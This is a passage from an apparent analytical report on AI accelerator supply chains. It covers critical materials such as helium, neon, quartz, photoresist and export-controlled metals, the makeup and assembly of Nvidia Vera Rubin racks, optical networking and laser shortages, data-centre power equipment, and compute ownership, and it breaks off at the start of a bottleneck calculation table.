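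New competitors can't fill the gap quickly. Jun He said that buyers were already turning to several suppliers, but that differences in how the suppliers' materials bend and expand made production harder to control. A slightly different cloth could ruin packages worth thousands of dollars each, so customers test a new cloth for a long time before switching to it to save a few dollars.

Customers can speed up expansion by paying in advance or promising to buy a fixed amount for several years, which shifts some of the supplier's risk to them. TSMC plans to publish its technical requirements six quarters before production and settle the scope of its tests a year before production. That should help a second supplier qualify sooner, though that supplier would still need the money for a factory.

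## Which materials could stop production if supply were cut

Making an accelerator takes several hundred materials, including the glass cloth and insulating film in its package. Many of the others are ordinary chemicals and metals with plenty of sellers, but a handful have so few suppliers that losing one supplier could stop production. An analyst needs a way to find these without studying every material.

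### A test for any material

To judge whether losing a material could stop production, it helps to know its share of the product's cost, how many suppliers it has, what could replace it, how many weeks of stock its users hold, and how long a new source would take to build.

The cost share shows whether a higher price would do any harm. Suppose an accelerator costs C to make and needs a quantity x of some material at price p. The material's share of the cost is:

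θ = p × x ÷ C

If the price rises by 1% and nothing else changes, the bill for the material rises by 1% of p × x. That sum is θ% of C, so:

percentage rise in cost ≈ θ × percentage rise in price

Akimitsu uses the same result. It overstates the effect of a very large price rise, because buyers then find ways to use less.

The accelerator in the packaging example cost $6,200 to make, including $4,400 of memory. If it also contains 62 cents' worth of a rare metal, the metal's θ is 0.01%. A tenfold rise in the metal's price, an increase of 900%, would add 0.09%, or $5.58, to the cost of the accelerator. Memory has a θ of 71%, so a tenfold rise in its price would bring the cost to $45,800, and even a 50% rise would add $2,200.

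A company that sells the accelerator for $30,000 can ignore the price of the metal, but it can't make the accelerator without it. Cheap inputs therefore threaten production through loss of supply, while memory is expensive enough that a price rise alone can do damage. Because cheap inputs are a small share of chipmakers' costs, chipmakers can also outbid almost every other user in a partial shortage.

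The relevant suppliers are those that make a material at the purity chipmakers need. China makes 87% of the world's silicon metal, by Akimitsu's figures, but most of it goes into aluminium alloys, solar panels and chemicals. Companies in Germany, the United States and Japan refine much of the far purer silicon used in chips.

Stocks matter in relation to the supply that has been lost:

weeks covered = stock in weeks of normal use ÷ share of supply lost

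A fab with six weeks of stock that loses 65% of its supply can keep running for about nine weeks. Production won't stop if another country can ship the material in that time, but it probably will if the only remedy is to build a new plant. How long a plant takes depends partly on how hard the product is to make. Lin points out that few companies make the furnaces for growing silicon crystals, but that these furnaces are fairly simple, so other countries could probably learn to build them.

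### Nine materials compared

| Material | What it does | Main suppliers | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Form the base of every chip | Five firms with about 90% of sales, led by Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco | Nothing |
| Photoresist | Coats the wafer so that light can print a pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, all Japanese | Another resist, after long testing |
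| High-purity quartz | Forms the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon | Two companies in Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Synthetic quartz, at a higher price |
| Neon | Fills the lasers of DUV machines | Ukraine until 2022, then mainly China | Recycled neon |
| Helium | Cools wafers and reveals leaks | United States, Qatar, Russia, Algeria | Recycled helium |
| Gallium | Goes into power and optical parts around the chip | China (99%) | Silicon in some power parts |
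| Germanium | Goes into thin films in transistors and into optical fibre | China, with smaller refiners in Belgium and Canada | Little in transistors |
| Tungsten | Connects transistors to the wiring above | China (79% of mining) | Molybdenum in some layers |
| Rare earths | Go into magnets, polishing powders and protective coatings for machines | China (90% of processing) | Weaker magnets, other powders |

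None of these materials costs much per accelerator. An accelerator like the B300 needs less than half a wafer of silicon in total, most of it for memory, and a blank wafer costs roughly $100 to $150. Silicon is therefore about 1% of the accelerator's cost at most, and the other materials cost far less.

Photoresist is the hardest of these materials to replace or stockpile. Japanese companies make nearly all of the resist for EUV machines, and each chipmaker adjusts its process to one particular product. Resist also spoils within months, so chipmakers can't store several years' supply. Faulty resist can do as much harm as a shortage. In January 2019 it forced TSMC to scrap a large number of wafers, which reduced the company's revenue that quarter by about $550 million.

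Later that year Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of EUV resist and two other chemicals to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing because Japan still granted licences and some resist came from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. If Japan had refused all licences, the two companies would have found it much harder to keep producing.

### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine

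Neon makes up most of the gas inside a DUV laser. EUV machines produce their light differently, but leading-edge chips still need DUV for many of their layers. SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* puts Ukraine's share of world neon production before Russia's 2022 invasion at 50% to 70%. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, were major suppliers to US customers, but neither could continue production by 11 March 2022, according to the US International Trade Commission. Ingas had made 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres of neon a month and sold about 75% of it to the chip industry, TechCentral reported.

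Estimates of how long chipmakers could keep producing varied widely. Deutsche Bank thought they held three to four weeks of stock on average, according to Tom's Hardware. KPMG (2022) said the plans many companies had made after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 could prevent disruption for only two to three months. TrendForce's *The Conflict Affects Semiconductor Gas Supply* (2022), published nine days before the invasion, predicted that stocks and suppliers elsewhere would keep production lines running, but at a higher cost.

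TrendForce was right. Worldwide chip sales rose slightly in 2022, and no large chipmaker reported stopping a line for lack of neon. The war outlasted both estimates of how long stocks would last, but the stocks gave chipmakers time to buy neon from China at several times the old price and to recycle more of the gas. South Korea also began to make its own neon and find other suppliers, which helped it prepare for the helium shortage four years later.

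### Quartz after Hurricane Helene

Wafer makers melt silicon in a quartz crucible at more than 1,400 degrees and slowly pull a single crystal from the melt. Impurities in the quartz would get into the silicon, so the crucible's inner surface has to be extremely pure. The mines at Spruce Pine supply most of the natural quartz this pure, commonly estimated at 70% to 90%.

The two mining companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work in late September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm flooded the town and damaged its roads, railway and power lines. The mines suffered less damage, and Sibelco restarted production about two weeks later. Wafer and chip output didn't fall.

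The Quartz Corp held stocks outside Spruce Pine, and the companies that make crucibles, grow crystals and slice wafers had their own. A long closure would have affected chipmakers only after all of these had run down. A two-week closure was too short to stop production, although analysts who had called Spruce Pine a single point of failure were right that supply was concentrated there.

### Helium and the 2026 Iran war

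The loss of Qatari helium has been much larger and longer than the quartz closure. Fabs blow helium behind a wafer to cool it during etching, and also use helium to find leaks and flush out other gases. The president of the US chipmaker Polar, quoted by 张, said 40% to 50% of the machines in a fab use it.

Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which it extracts while processing natural gas. In March 2026, production stopped after Iranian attacks on the Ras Laffan gas complex, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Around 200 special containers were stranded, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026). Liquid helium slowly boils away, so it keeps for only about 45 days in transit, as Tom's Hardware reports. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) expected the first weeks to be the hardest, because suppliers had to move their containers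 to other sources.

Taiwan was especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nearly 88% of Taiwan's imports of rare gases, which include helium, came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea got about 65% of its helium from Qatar.

Fortune (2026) puts world helium supply in 2025 at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at 170 million. Losing a third of that supply would still leave about 123 million, nearly three times what chip companies use, which is roughly a quarter of demand, or about 43 million. If they kept buying their usual amount and nobody used stocks, everyone else would have to cut consumption by 37%.

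This is close to what the cost-share result predicts. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the ratings agency Moody's told Petroni and Orru (*Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*) that chip companies have "almost no sensitivity to high helium prices" and can outbid nearly all other users. GlobalFoundries, a US foundry, expected securing supplies to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point per quarter in 2026, according to Hutcheson (2026, *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*).

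Stocks and recycling also helped. The gas company Linde had opened a storage cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold 85 million cubic metres, half a year's world demand, though it may not have been full. Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium in stock to last until June. Hutcheson says TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. At 85%, it has to buy only 15 units for every 100 it uses, so a stock equal to six weeks of use would last 40 weeks if deliveries stopped. Stock figures are therefore hard to compare between fabs without knowing how much each one recycles.

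The United States replaced much of the lost supply. By July it had become the main source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Its helium exports have risen by 70% since the war began.

Chip output does not seem to have fallen. Hutcheson found no measurable effect after ten weeks, and in June TSMC still expected no significant effect. Memory shipments were still growing in the third quarter.

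But the shortage continued into the autumn. By October, helium's spot price had tripled and some suppliers were drawing on their underground reserves. Qatar has restarted some production but says a full recovery will take at least three years. Russia also imposed temporary export controls in April, and China banned exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption.

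In October the US Department of Energy designated helium a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers. The government no longer has a stockpile to release, because it finished selling its helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

### China's restrictions on metals

China's measures differ from these disruptions caused by war and weather because the Chinese government chose whom to cut off and can reverse its decision. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and had added antimony by September 2024, according to *China suspends ban on gallium, germanium, antimony exports to US* (Mishra, 2025). Stricter measures followed, mostly during disputes over US chip controls and tariffs. After Presidents Xi and Trump met in October 2025, China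 suspended some of these measures for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the suspensions by about two months.

| Introduced | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to September 2024 | Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of these metals to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users | In force |
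| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Outside the suspensions |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The dates come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban still applies, and Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the 2025 truce left the April licences in place. Headlines about a "lifted" ban are therefore misleading, since a US company that buys gallium from China still needs a licence and the ban could return within weeks. In June 2026, during the truce, China said it would refuse export permits for dual-use goods to ten US companies (Sadden, 2026).

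The suspended October 2025 rules were aimed most directly at chips. Chinese officials would have reviewed case by case any exports for making processors of 14 nanometres or below. One of the rules would also have applied to certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. A threshold that low makes sense only as a way to control access, because the price of an input worth 0.1% of a product hardly affects the product's cost.

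Gallium prices outside China rose sharply, but China's export restrictions don't seem to have reduced AI chip output. China kept issuing some licences, buyers had stocks, and metal also reached the United States through other countries. The clearest damage was in the car industry, where Ford and Suzuki paused some production in 2025 because they lacked parts containing rare earths.

Accelerators also contain very little of these metals. Their processor and memory dies are silicon, although Akimitsu lists gallium among the inputs to chips. Gallium is more important in the surrounding equipment, such as efficient power supplies and the lasers that send data through optical fibre. A long gallium shortage could delay a data centre without affecting the fab that makes its processors.

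Advanced transistors use germanium in tiny amounts. A film 40 nanometres thick that covers an entire wafer and is 30% germanium contains about 5 milligrams of it. Even if 90% were wasted during deposition, one kilogram of germanium would be enough for about 20,000 wafers.

A tungsten film 100 nanometres thick over a whole wafer weighs about 0.14 grams, and the world produced roughly 85,000 tonnes of tungsten in 2025, so a general shortage would be unlikely to leave chipmakers without it. The greater risk is a disruption at the few companies, mainly in South Korea, Japan and China, that turn tungsten into the very pure gas fabs need.

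Rare earths matter mostly to the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Strong rare-earth magnets move the stages that position wafers inside lithography machines, and coatings of yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching machines. A shortage would delay new machines and spare parts before it reduced the output of existing fabs.

### Ore is widespread, refineries are not

China's hold on these minerals comes more from processing than from reserves. It has 52% of the world's rare-earth reserves but does 69% of the mining and 90% of the processing. For graphite, the figures are 32%, 78% and 93%. Akimitsu compared five minerals using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration. Mining was more concentrated than reserves for all five, and refining was more concentrated still for the four with refining data.

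Part of this pattern is expected, because reserves include unmined ore and so countries without a single mine count towards the total. The comparison still shows that most countries short of these metals lack plants rather than ore. They can build plants, though a plant may take years and a new mine a decade or more.

Gallium should be one of the easier materials to replace if supply were cut. It occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so existing alumina refineries can add equipment to extract it, and no new mine is needed. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. A study cited by Akimitsu estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production.

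The main obstacle to producing gallium outside China is financial. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese metal became available, and Chinese producers could lower their prices again as soon as a new plant opened elsewhere. Governments that want a second source will probably have to guarantee a price or promise to buy the output for years.

### How much of the alarm is justified

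The materials with the most concentrated supply are not necessarily the greatest risks to AI chip production. Akimitsu's concentration index (HHI) for gallium is 9,804 out of 10,000, but gallium is little used in making AI chips. Photoresist gets much less political attention, although leading-edge chips can't be made without it.

AI chips are likely to be among the last products affected by a partial shortage. A Bloomberg Economics analyst quoted in IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* expected chipmakers to prioritize higher-margin AI chips in a long helium shortage. Foundries could maintain AI chip output by making fewer phone and PC chips, as they could after a loss of Taiwanese fabs. Memory makers have less room to adjust because HBM is already in short supply.

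Past disruptions offer only limited reassurance. The Spruce Pine shutdown cut off most of the world's high-purity quartz for two weeks, and Qatar's closure removed a third of the helium supply for months. The loss of Ukraine's neon came closest to being both large and long, but China could make more neon and the gas can be recycled. Nobody has had to replace most of the world's EUV photoresist for a year. An earthquake or war that stopped several Japanese chemical plants could make that necessary, and paying more would not help if no plants existed that could make a substitute.

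Offering to pay more also doesn't secure a material when a government forbids its sale. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the latest extension of the suspension pauses the restrictions aimed at the United States but leaves China's wider system of export controls in place.

For many of these metals, the simplest protection is to buy more in advance. At 62 cents per accelerator, enough of a trace metal for five million accelerators would cost $3.1 million, about as much as 100 finished accelerators at $30,000 each. Helium is harder to stockpile because it needs caverns or constant refrigeration. Photoresist degrades in storage, so a chipmaker that wants protection has to test and approve a second supplier, preferably one with a factory outside Japan.

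## Servers, networks, power equipment and cloud firms

A packaged accelerator must be wired to other chips, powered and cooled before it can be used. Nvidia now designs most of the equipment for this as a single product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack about 2.3 metres tall that weighs nearly two tonnes.

### What is in a rack

The counts below come from GIGABYTE's specification for its version of the rack, *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, and from Chu, Patel and Nishball's *Vera Rubin* (2026).

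| Part | Number per rack | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 72 | Does the AI arithmetic | Nvidia |
| Vera CPU | 36 | Runs ordinary programs and feeds the GPUs | Nvidia |
| NVLink switch chip | 36, in 9 trays | Connects the GPUs to one another | Nvidia |
| Network adapter | 144 | Connects the GPUs to other racks | Nvidia |
| Circuit boards | Several in each of 18 compute trays | Carry power and signals between chips | Victory Giant, Unimicron |
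| Copper cable cartridge | 4 | Joins the compute trays to the switches | Amphenol |
| Power shelf | 4 | Turns alternating current into direct current | Delta, Flex, Lite-On |
| Cold plates and pipes | Throughout | Carry heat away in liquid | AVC, Auras, Boyd |

Each compute tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs. In the Blackwell generation, workers connected the parts of a tray with cables, which Chu and colleagues call the major point of failure in assembly. Rubin's trays have no cables because their modules plug into a board across the middle of the tray. Nvidia says this cuts the assembly time for a tray from two hours to five minutes.

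The power shelves feed a copper bar at the back of the rack at about 54 volts. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* puts the rack's power at 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on its settings. Current is power divided by voltage, so at 230 kilowatts the bar carries about 4,300 amperes, which takes a lot of copper. At 800 volts, which Nvidia plans for later racks, the same power would need only about 290 amperes. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a maximum of 110 kilowatts per shelf, so four shelves can supply 440 kilowatts and the rack can keep running if one fails.

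Nvidia now lets its customers change less of the design. It offered a version of Blackwell that spread the GPUs over two racks, for buildings that couldn't cool more than 100 kilowatts in one place, but it sells the 72-GPU Rubin system only as a single rack. A customer with an older building has to refit it or buy Nvidia's smaller eight-GPU servers.

Particle News' *Nvidia details Vera Rubin AI rack with 10x performance per watt* reports that the rack has about 1.3 million components from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries. One missing connector can hold up the whole rack, just as a missing cheap material can hold up a chip. The GPUs in the delayed rack would be worth $2.2 million at $30,000 each, and that price is probably too low for Rubin.

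### Who assembles the racks

Three Taiwanese contract manufacturers, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, do much of the assembly of AI servers. They mount the chips on boards, build and test the trays, slide the trays into racks and connect the coolant. They then check for leaks and run demanding programs to find weak parts before shipment.

Many firms can put finished trays into a rack, but fewer may be able to make the trays. Stock LLM Wiki's *Vera Rubin NVL72 整機櫃技術與供應鏈報告* (2026), an investors' report that looks machine-written, names Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as the only companies with automated production of Rubin compute trays. If that is right, a fire at one tray factory would disrupt supply more than one would expect from the number of server brands.

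AI server assembly takes place mainly in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans for Foxconn to build its AI systems in Houston and for Wistron to do so in Fort Worth. Quanta has plants in California and Tennessee. Supermicro, which sells servers under its own name, is also expanding and manufactures in the United States, according to StorageReview's *Supermicro Expands Liquid Cooling for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

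Hyperscalers often buy directly from the contract manufacturers. Smaller customers tend to buy from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise or Supermicro, and Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also contract out part of their manufacturing. The price of one GPU can therefore appear in the revenue of Nvidia, Foxconn and Dell. Trade figures can also mislead, because Nvidia may bill a Taiwanese company for chips that go into a rack in Mexico and end up in a data centre in Ohio.

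### Why thousands of chips need a fast network

Developers train a large model on thousands of accelerators because one would take far too long. In a simple arrangement, each rack holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the racks average their corrections to the weights so the copies stay identical.

Take the model with 70 billion weights from the memory example. At two bytes per correction, each copy produces 140 gigabytes of corrections, and its 72 GPUs handle an equal share each. With the usual method of averaging, a GPU sends about twice its share:

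time per exchange ≈ 2 × (140 gigabytes ÷ 72) ÷ speed of the GPU's link

Each Rubin GPU has two network adapters, which together send 200 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes about 0.02 seconds. Over a 10-gigabit office network it would take 3.1 seconds. If each step's calculations take two seconds and the GPUs can't do anything else during the exchange, they would be idle 61% of the time. Engineers can overlap some of the communication with the calculations, but not enough to make up for a network that slow.

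GPUs inside a rack exchange data more often than GPUs in different racks, because they work on parts of the same copy of the model and use one another's intermediate results many times in each step. NVLink, Nvidia's connection within the rack, lets each GPU send 1.8 terabytes per second, nine times as much as it can send to other racks. Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack.

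NVLink signals travel through copper, which is cheap and reliable but works at these speeds only over a metre or two. Most links between racks use optical fibre. At each end, a finger-sized plug-in module called a transceiver turns electrical signals into light and back. It contains lasers, light detectors and a chip that cleans up the signal.

Large clusters need many transceivers. One of the newest switch chips can handle 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 64 Rubin GPUs at full speed, so a bigger cluster needs several layers of switches. If a network has two layers with equal capacity and every link is optical, each adapter needs two transceivers for its link to the first layer and two more for the matching link to the second. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with two adapters each would then need 800,000 transceivers.

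Nvidia sells two kinds of network to connect racks. InfiniBand came from supercomputing, and Nvidia acquired it by buying the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. Spectrum-X is a version of Ethernet, the standard that most other data centres use.

Broadcom, Nvidia's strongest rival in networking, sells Ethernet switch chips that other companies build into switches. Its executives said in the September 2026 earnings call that nearly all the hyperscalers building AI clusters used its Tomahawk 6 chip, including some that didn't buy its accelerators (Statementdog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). A cloud company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs may therefore still depend on Broadcom for its network. Custom accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI revenue in the quarter reported, which leaves about $4.5 billion for networking. Broadcom has also begun to compete inside the rack with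 Tomahawk Ultra, a faster-responding Ethernet chip.

China's Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest transceiver makers, along with Coherent in the United States. Innolight and Eoptolink also manufacture in Thailand. Broadcom and Marvell make many of the signal chips. Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom are important suppliers of lasers.

### Shortages of lasers and circuit boards

*Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* (Lee, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Natarajan Ramachandran, a marketing director at Broadcom, described a definite constraint on lasers and an "unexpected" one on printed circuit boards. The wait for the small boards inside transceivers had grown from about six weeks to six months because both Taiwanese and Chinese makers were near full capacity. He wasn't very worried, since new suppliers were entering the market and existing ones were expanding.

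The length of the waits by the end of the year is less clear. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) still listed optical parts and circuit boards among Broadcom's constraints, but it gave no new delivery times, and its account closely resembles the March remarks. The suppliers' actions are better evidence that lasers remained scarce. In September Broadcom said it had expanded its laser factories that year and would expand them significantly more over the next two years, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

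Many of these lasers need indium phosphide, a crystal that efficiently emits light at the wavelengths that travel well through fibre. Silicon doesn't emit light efficiently at those wavelengths, so TSMC can't relieve the shortage with its ordinary processes. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, reported that supply was 30% below what customers needed in July. Lumentum and Coherent have most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, and Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each. Those investments suggest that lasers are hard to get, although Lumentum does benefit from customers' fear of missing out.

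Marvell went further in November, agreeing to buy Lumentum in a deal that values Lumentum at $115 billion. Move the Needle's *Marvell agrees $115 billion Lumentum acquisition to expand AI connectivity* (2026) gives the first half of 2028 as the expected closing date. The purchase would put Marvell's signal chips and Lumentum's lasers under one owner but would not by itself add capacity.

New switches with co-packaged optics will need different lasers. These switches place the parts that convert signals to light beside the switch chip, which saves much of the power needed to drive signals across a circuit board. By July 2026 Nvidia and Broadcom were shipping them in small numbers. TechNews' *NVIDIA、Broadcom CPO 交換器展開小量出貨，光引擎良率、先進封裝產能成擴產最大瓶頸* (2026) reports TrendForce's view that the yield of the optical parts and the capacity for advanced packaging were the main limits on output. According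 to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会*, Lumentum expects demand for its most powerful lasers to rise sharply in the second half of 2027 and its leading customers to install the switches in large numbers in 2028. Chu and colleagues expect switches with ordinary plug-in transceivers to remain more common in the Rubin generation.

Operators can still use their GPUs during a shortage of optical transceivers. They can run separate models on individual racks, or build a network with less capacity between its layers. Either option works better for answering users' questions than for training a large model. A shortage would therefore limit cluster size before it limited the number of working accelerators.

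### The building has its own supply chain

Electricity usually reaches a large data centre at more than 100,000 volts. Transformers lower the voltage in stages, and switchgear (heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers) directs the current and isolates faults. Batteries keep the computers running during a power cut until diesel generators start. Pumps move coolant through the racks to a heat exchanger, where a separate water circuit carries the heat outside. Nvidia's Rubin systems accept water as warm as 45°C, so in most climates outdoor air can cool the water without refrigeration.

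The waits below are approximate and apply to orders placed in the United States in the second half of 2025. Construction has boomed since then, so waits for most of this equipment are unlikely to be shorter in late 2026.

| Equipment | Main makers | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova | 2 to 3 years |
| Switchgear | Eaton, Schneider Electric, ABB, Siemens | About 1 year, longer for high voltages |
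| Large gas turbine | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 3 to 5 years |
| Diesel backup generator | Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce | 1 to 2 years |
| Cooling equipment | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, Carrier, Trane | Several months to 1 year |

Developers buy gas turbines when the grid can't supply a site soon enough. The three companies in the table make most of the world's large turbines. They depend on a few specialised foundries for the blades, which have to survive extreme heat. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner but usually burn more gas for the same electricity. Elon Musk's xAI used mobile turbines to start its first data centre in Memphis before the grid connection was ready.

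A transformer can take two to two and a half years to arrive, compared with six months for a chip to go from silicon to rental. The developer therefore has to order the transformer before anyone knows exactly which accelerators the building will hold. AI firms also compete for transformers with utilities replacing old equipment and companies building wind farms.

If 100,000 B300 accelerators wait three months for electricity, their owner loses about $1.5 billion in potential rent at $7.10 an hour each, the lowest rental price given earlier. This explains why AI firms will pay well above the normal price for a turbine or an existing grid connection.

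An operator that is short of power can also run its racks at a lower power setting. With 100 megawatts available for Rubin racks, it could run about 430 of them at 230 kilowatts each or 530 at 190. Chu and colleagues say that the higher setting uses 20% more power but raises performance by much less. The lower setting therefore gives a company more computing in total, unless it has too few chips to use all its power at that setting. An analyst who divides a site's power by the maximum rating of a GPU may underestimate how many GPUs the site holds.

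### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of these were running. The estimate is 16 million if the delay between sale and operation is three months, and 12 million if it is six.

The gap is this large mainly because sales are growing so fast. If the stock grows at a steady rate and few chips fail, then:

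share running ≈ 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

The stock of chips tripled in 2025. At that rate, a three-month delay in installing them leaves 76% running and a six-month delay leaves 58%, close to Epoch AI's range. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, 82% would be running even with a six-month delay. A narrower gap between the total stock and the chips running would therefore not prove that companies had become faster at installing them.

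Installation has become faster. The US cloud firm CoreWeave said in May 2025 it needed about three months between receiving equipment and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it was citing weeks. But these times apply to buildings that are ready. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's problem was a shortage of finished buildings near power, and that it could end up storing chips it couldn't plug in.

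Broadcom allows for the same problem in its forecasts. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September 2026 that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether customers could deploy them in time. The customers' plans for the next two fiscal years total about 30 gigawatts. Tan was confident of selling them $350 billion of chips over that period but did not promise that all 30 gigawatts would be running. CRN reports that a lack of memory can also hold up a finished accelerator.

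Sales figures can run ahead of deliveries because a chip designer may record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, weeks before the cloud company gets a rack. An estimate of how many models the world can train this month should include only chips that have power. A check of whether TSMC's output matches its customers' orders should include all the chips made, even those in warehouses.

### Who owns the computers and who uses them

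Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the total, and Meta owned roughly a tenth. These figures cover chips from the five main designers, including some not yet installed.

It is hard to tell who uses AI chips from who owns them. Google assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Meta uses much of its capacity to choose posts and advertisements. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly rents, so a table of owners would list nearly all of its capacity under other companies' names. It had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 15% of the world's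 running total.

Smaller GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, specialise in renting out accelerators. CoreWeave is the best known, and others include Nebius in the Netherlands, Nscale in Britain, and Lambda and Crusoe in the United States. Many borrow heavily to buy GPUs, using the chips and long-term rental contracts as security. Neoclouds have often brought new hardware into service quickly, and some charge much less than the hyperscalers. Nvidia has reason to support them with chips and investment, because the largest hyperscalers are developing their own accelerators.

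Hyperscalers also buy capacity from other cloud firms, including neoclouds. Meta signed large contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google in 2025, although it was already one of the world's largest owners of AI compute. When a hyperscaler needs capacity this year, a neocloud's finished building can be worth more than a cheaper site that won't have electricity until 2028.

Rival AI companies also rent computing capacity from each other. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rent was apparently worth more to xAI than using the chips itself.

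The owner of AI chips need not be a technology company. In June 2026 Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a programme to finance accelerators for Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first $35 billion pays for one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. Outside investors provide the money, and Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's future value. An analyst on the September call put Broadcom's maximum exposure from this first deal at about $29 billion. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom, which sold the chips, could therefore bear some of the loss.

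A project in Narvik, in northern Norway, shows how the owners and users of AI chips can be spread across several countries. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent AI capacity there from a joint venture between the British firm Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. A German manufacturer could then use a model on Microsoft's cloud that runs on the Narvik chips. It might not know where the chips are, and the joint venture might not know who is using them. Cloud firms hold some of the records that link users to chips, which is one reason governments see these firms as a possible means of oversight.

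Adding rented capacity to owned capacity counts many chips twice. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using Trainium2 capacity equivalent to half a million H100s at Amazon's site in Indiana. That capacity counts toward Amazon's total in a study of hardware ownership, Anthropic's in a study of who can train large models, and Indiana's in a study of electricity demand.

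## Working out which stage limits output

Buildings and power determine when finished accelerators can be used, but the number finished depends mostly on the supply of processors, packaging and memory. Each accelerator needs these three in fixed proportions, so a company that has run out of memory cannot finish more accelerators, even if it has spare processor dies.

### The smallest of three numbers

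To find the limit, an analyst works out how many accelerators each supply would allow if the other two were unlimited, and takes the smallest result:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of:

- processor wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator
- packaging wafers × packages per wafer
- memory supply ÷ memory per accelerator

The packaging yield applies to all three because a failed package wastes its dies, its memory and its place on the packaging line.

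Suppose the world's entire supply for 2025 had gone into B300s. Epoch AI puts that supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million leading-edge processor wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and about $31.6 billion of HBM. These figures allow for production delays. The processor wafer count, for example, covers roughly September 2024 to August 2025, because dies finished later would have gone into accelerators sold in 2026.

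The per-chip figures come from Epoch AI's cost estimate for the closely related B200, which gives two dies of about 800 square millimetres, a central estimate of 60% for die yield and a memory price of about $15 per gigabyte. At that yield, 39 of the 65 dies on a wafer work. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per accelerator, and Epoch AI prices a wafer of this type of CoWoS at $17,000, which suggests about 15 packages per wafer. The calculation below uses the middle of each supply range and a packaging yield of 90%.

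| Supply | Amount in 2025 | Use per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
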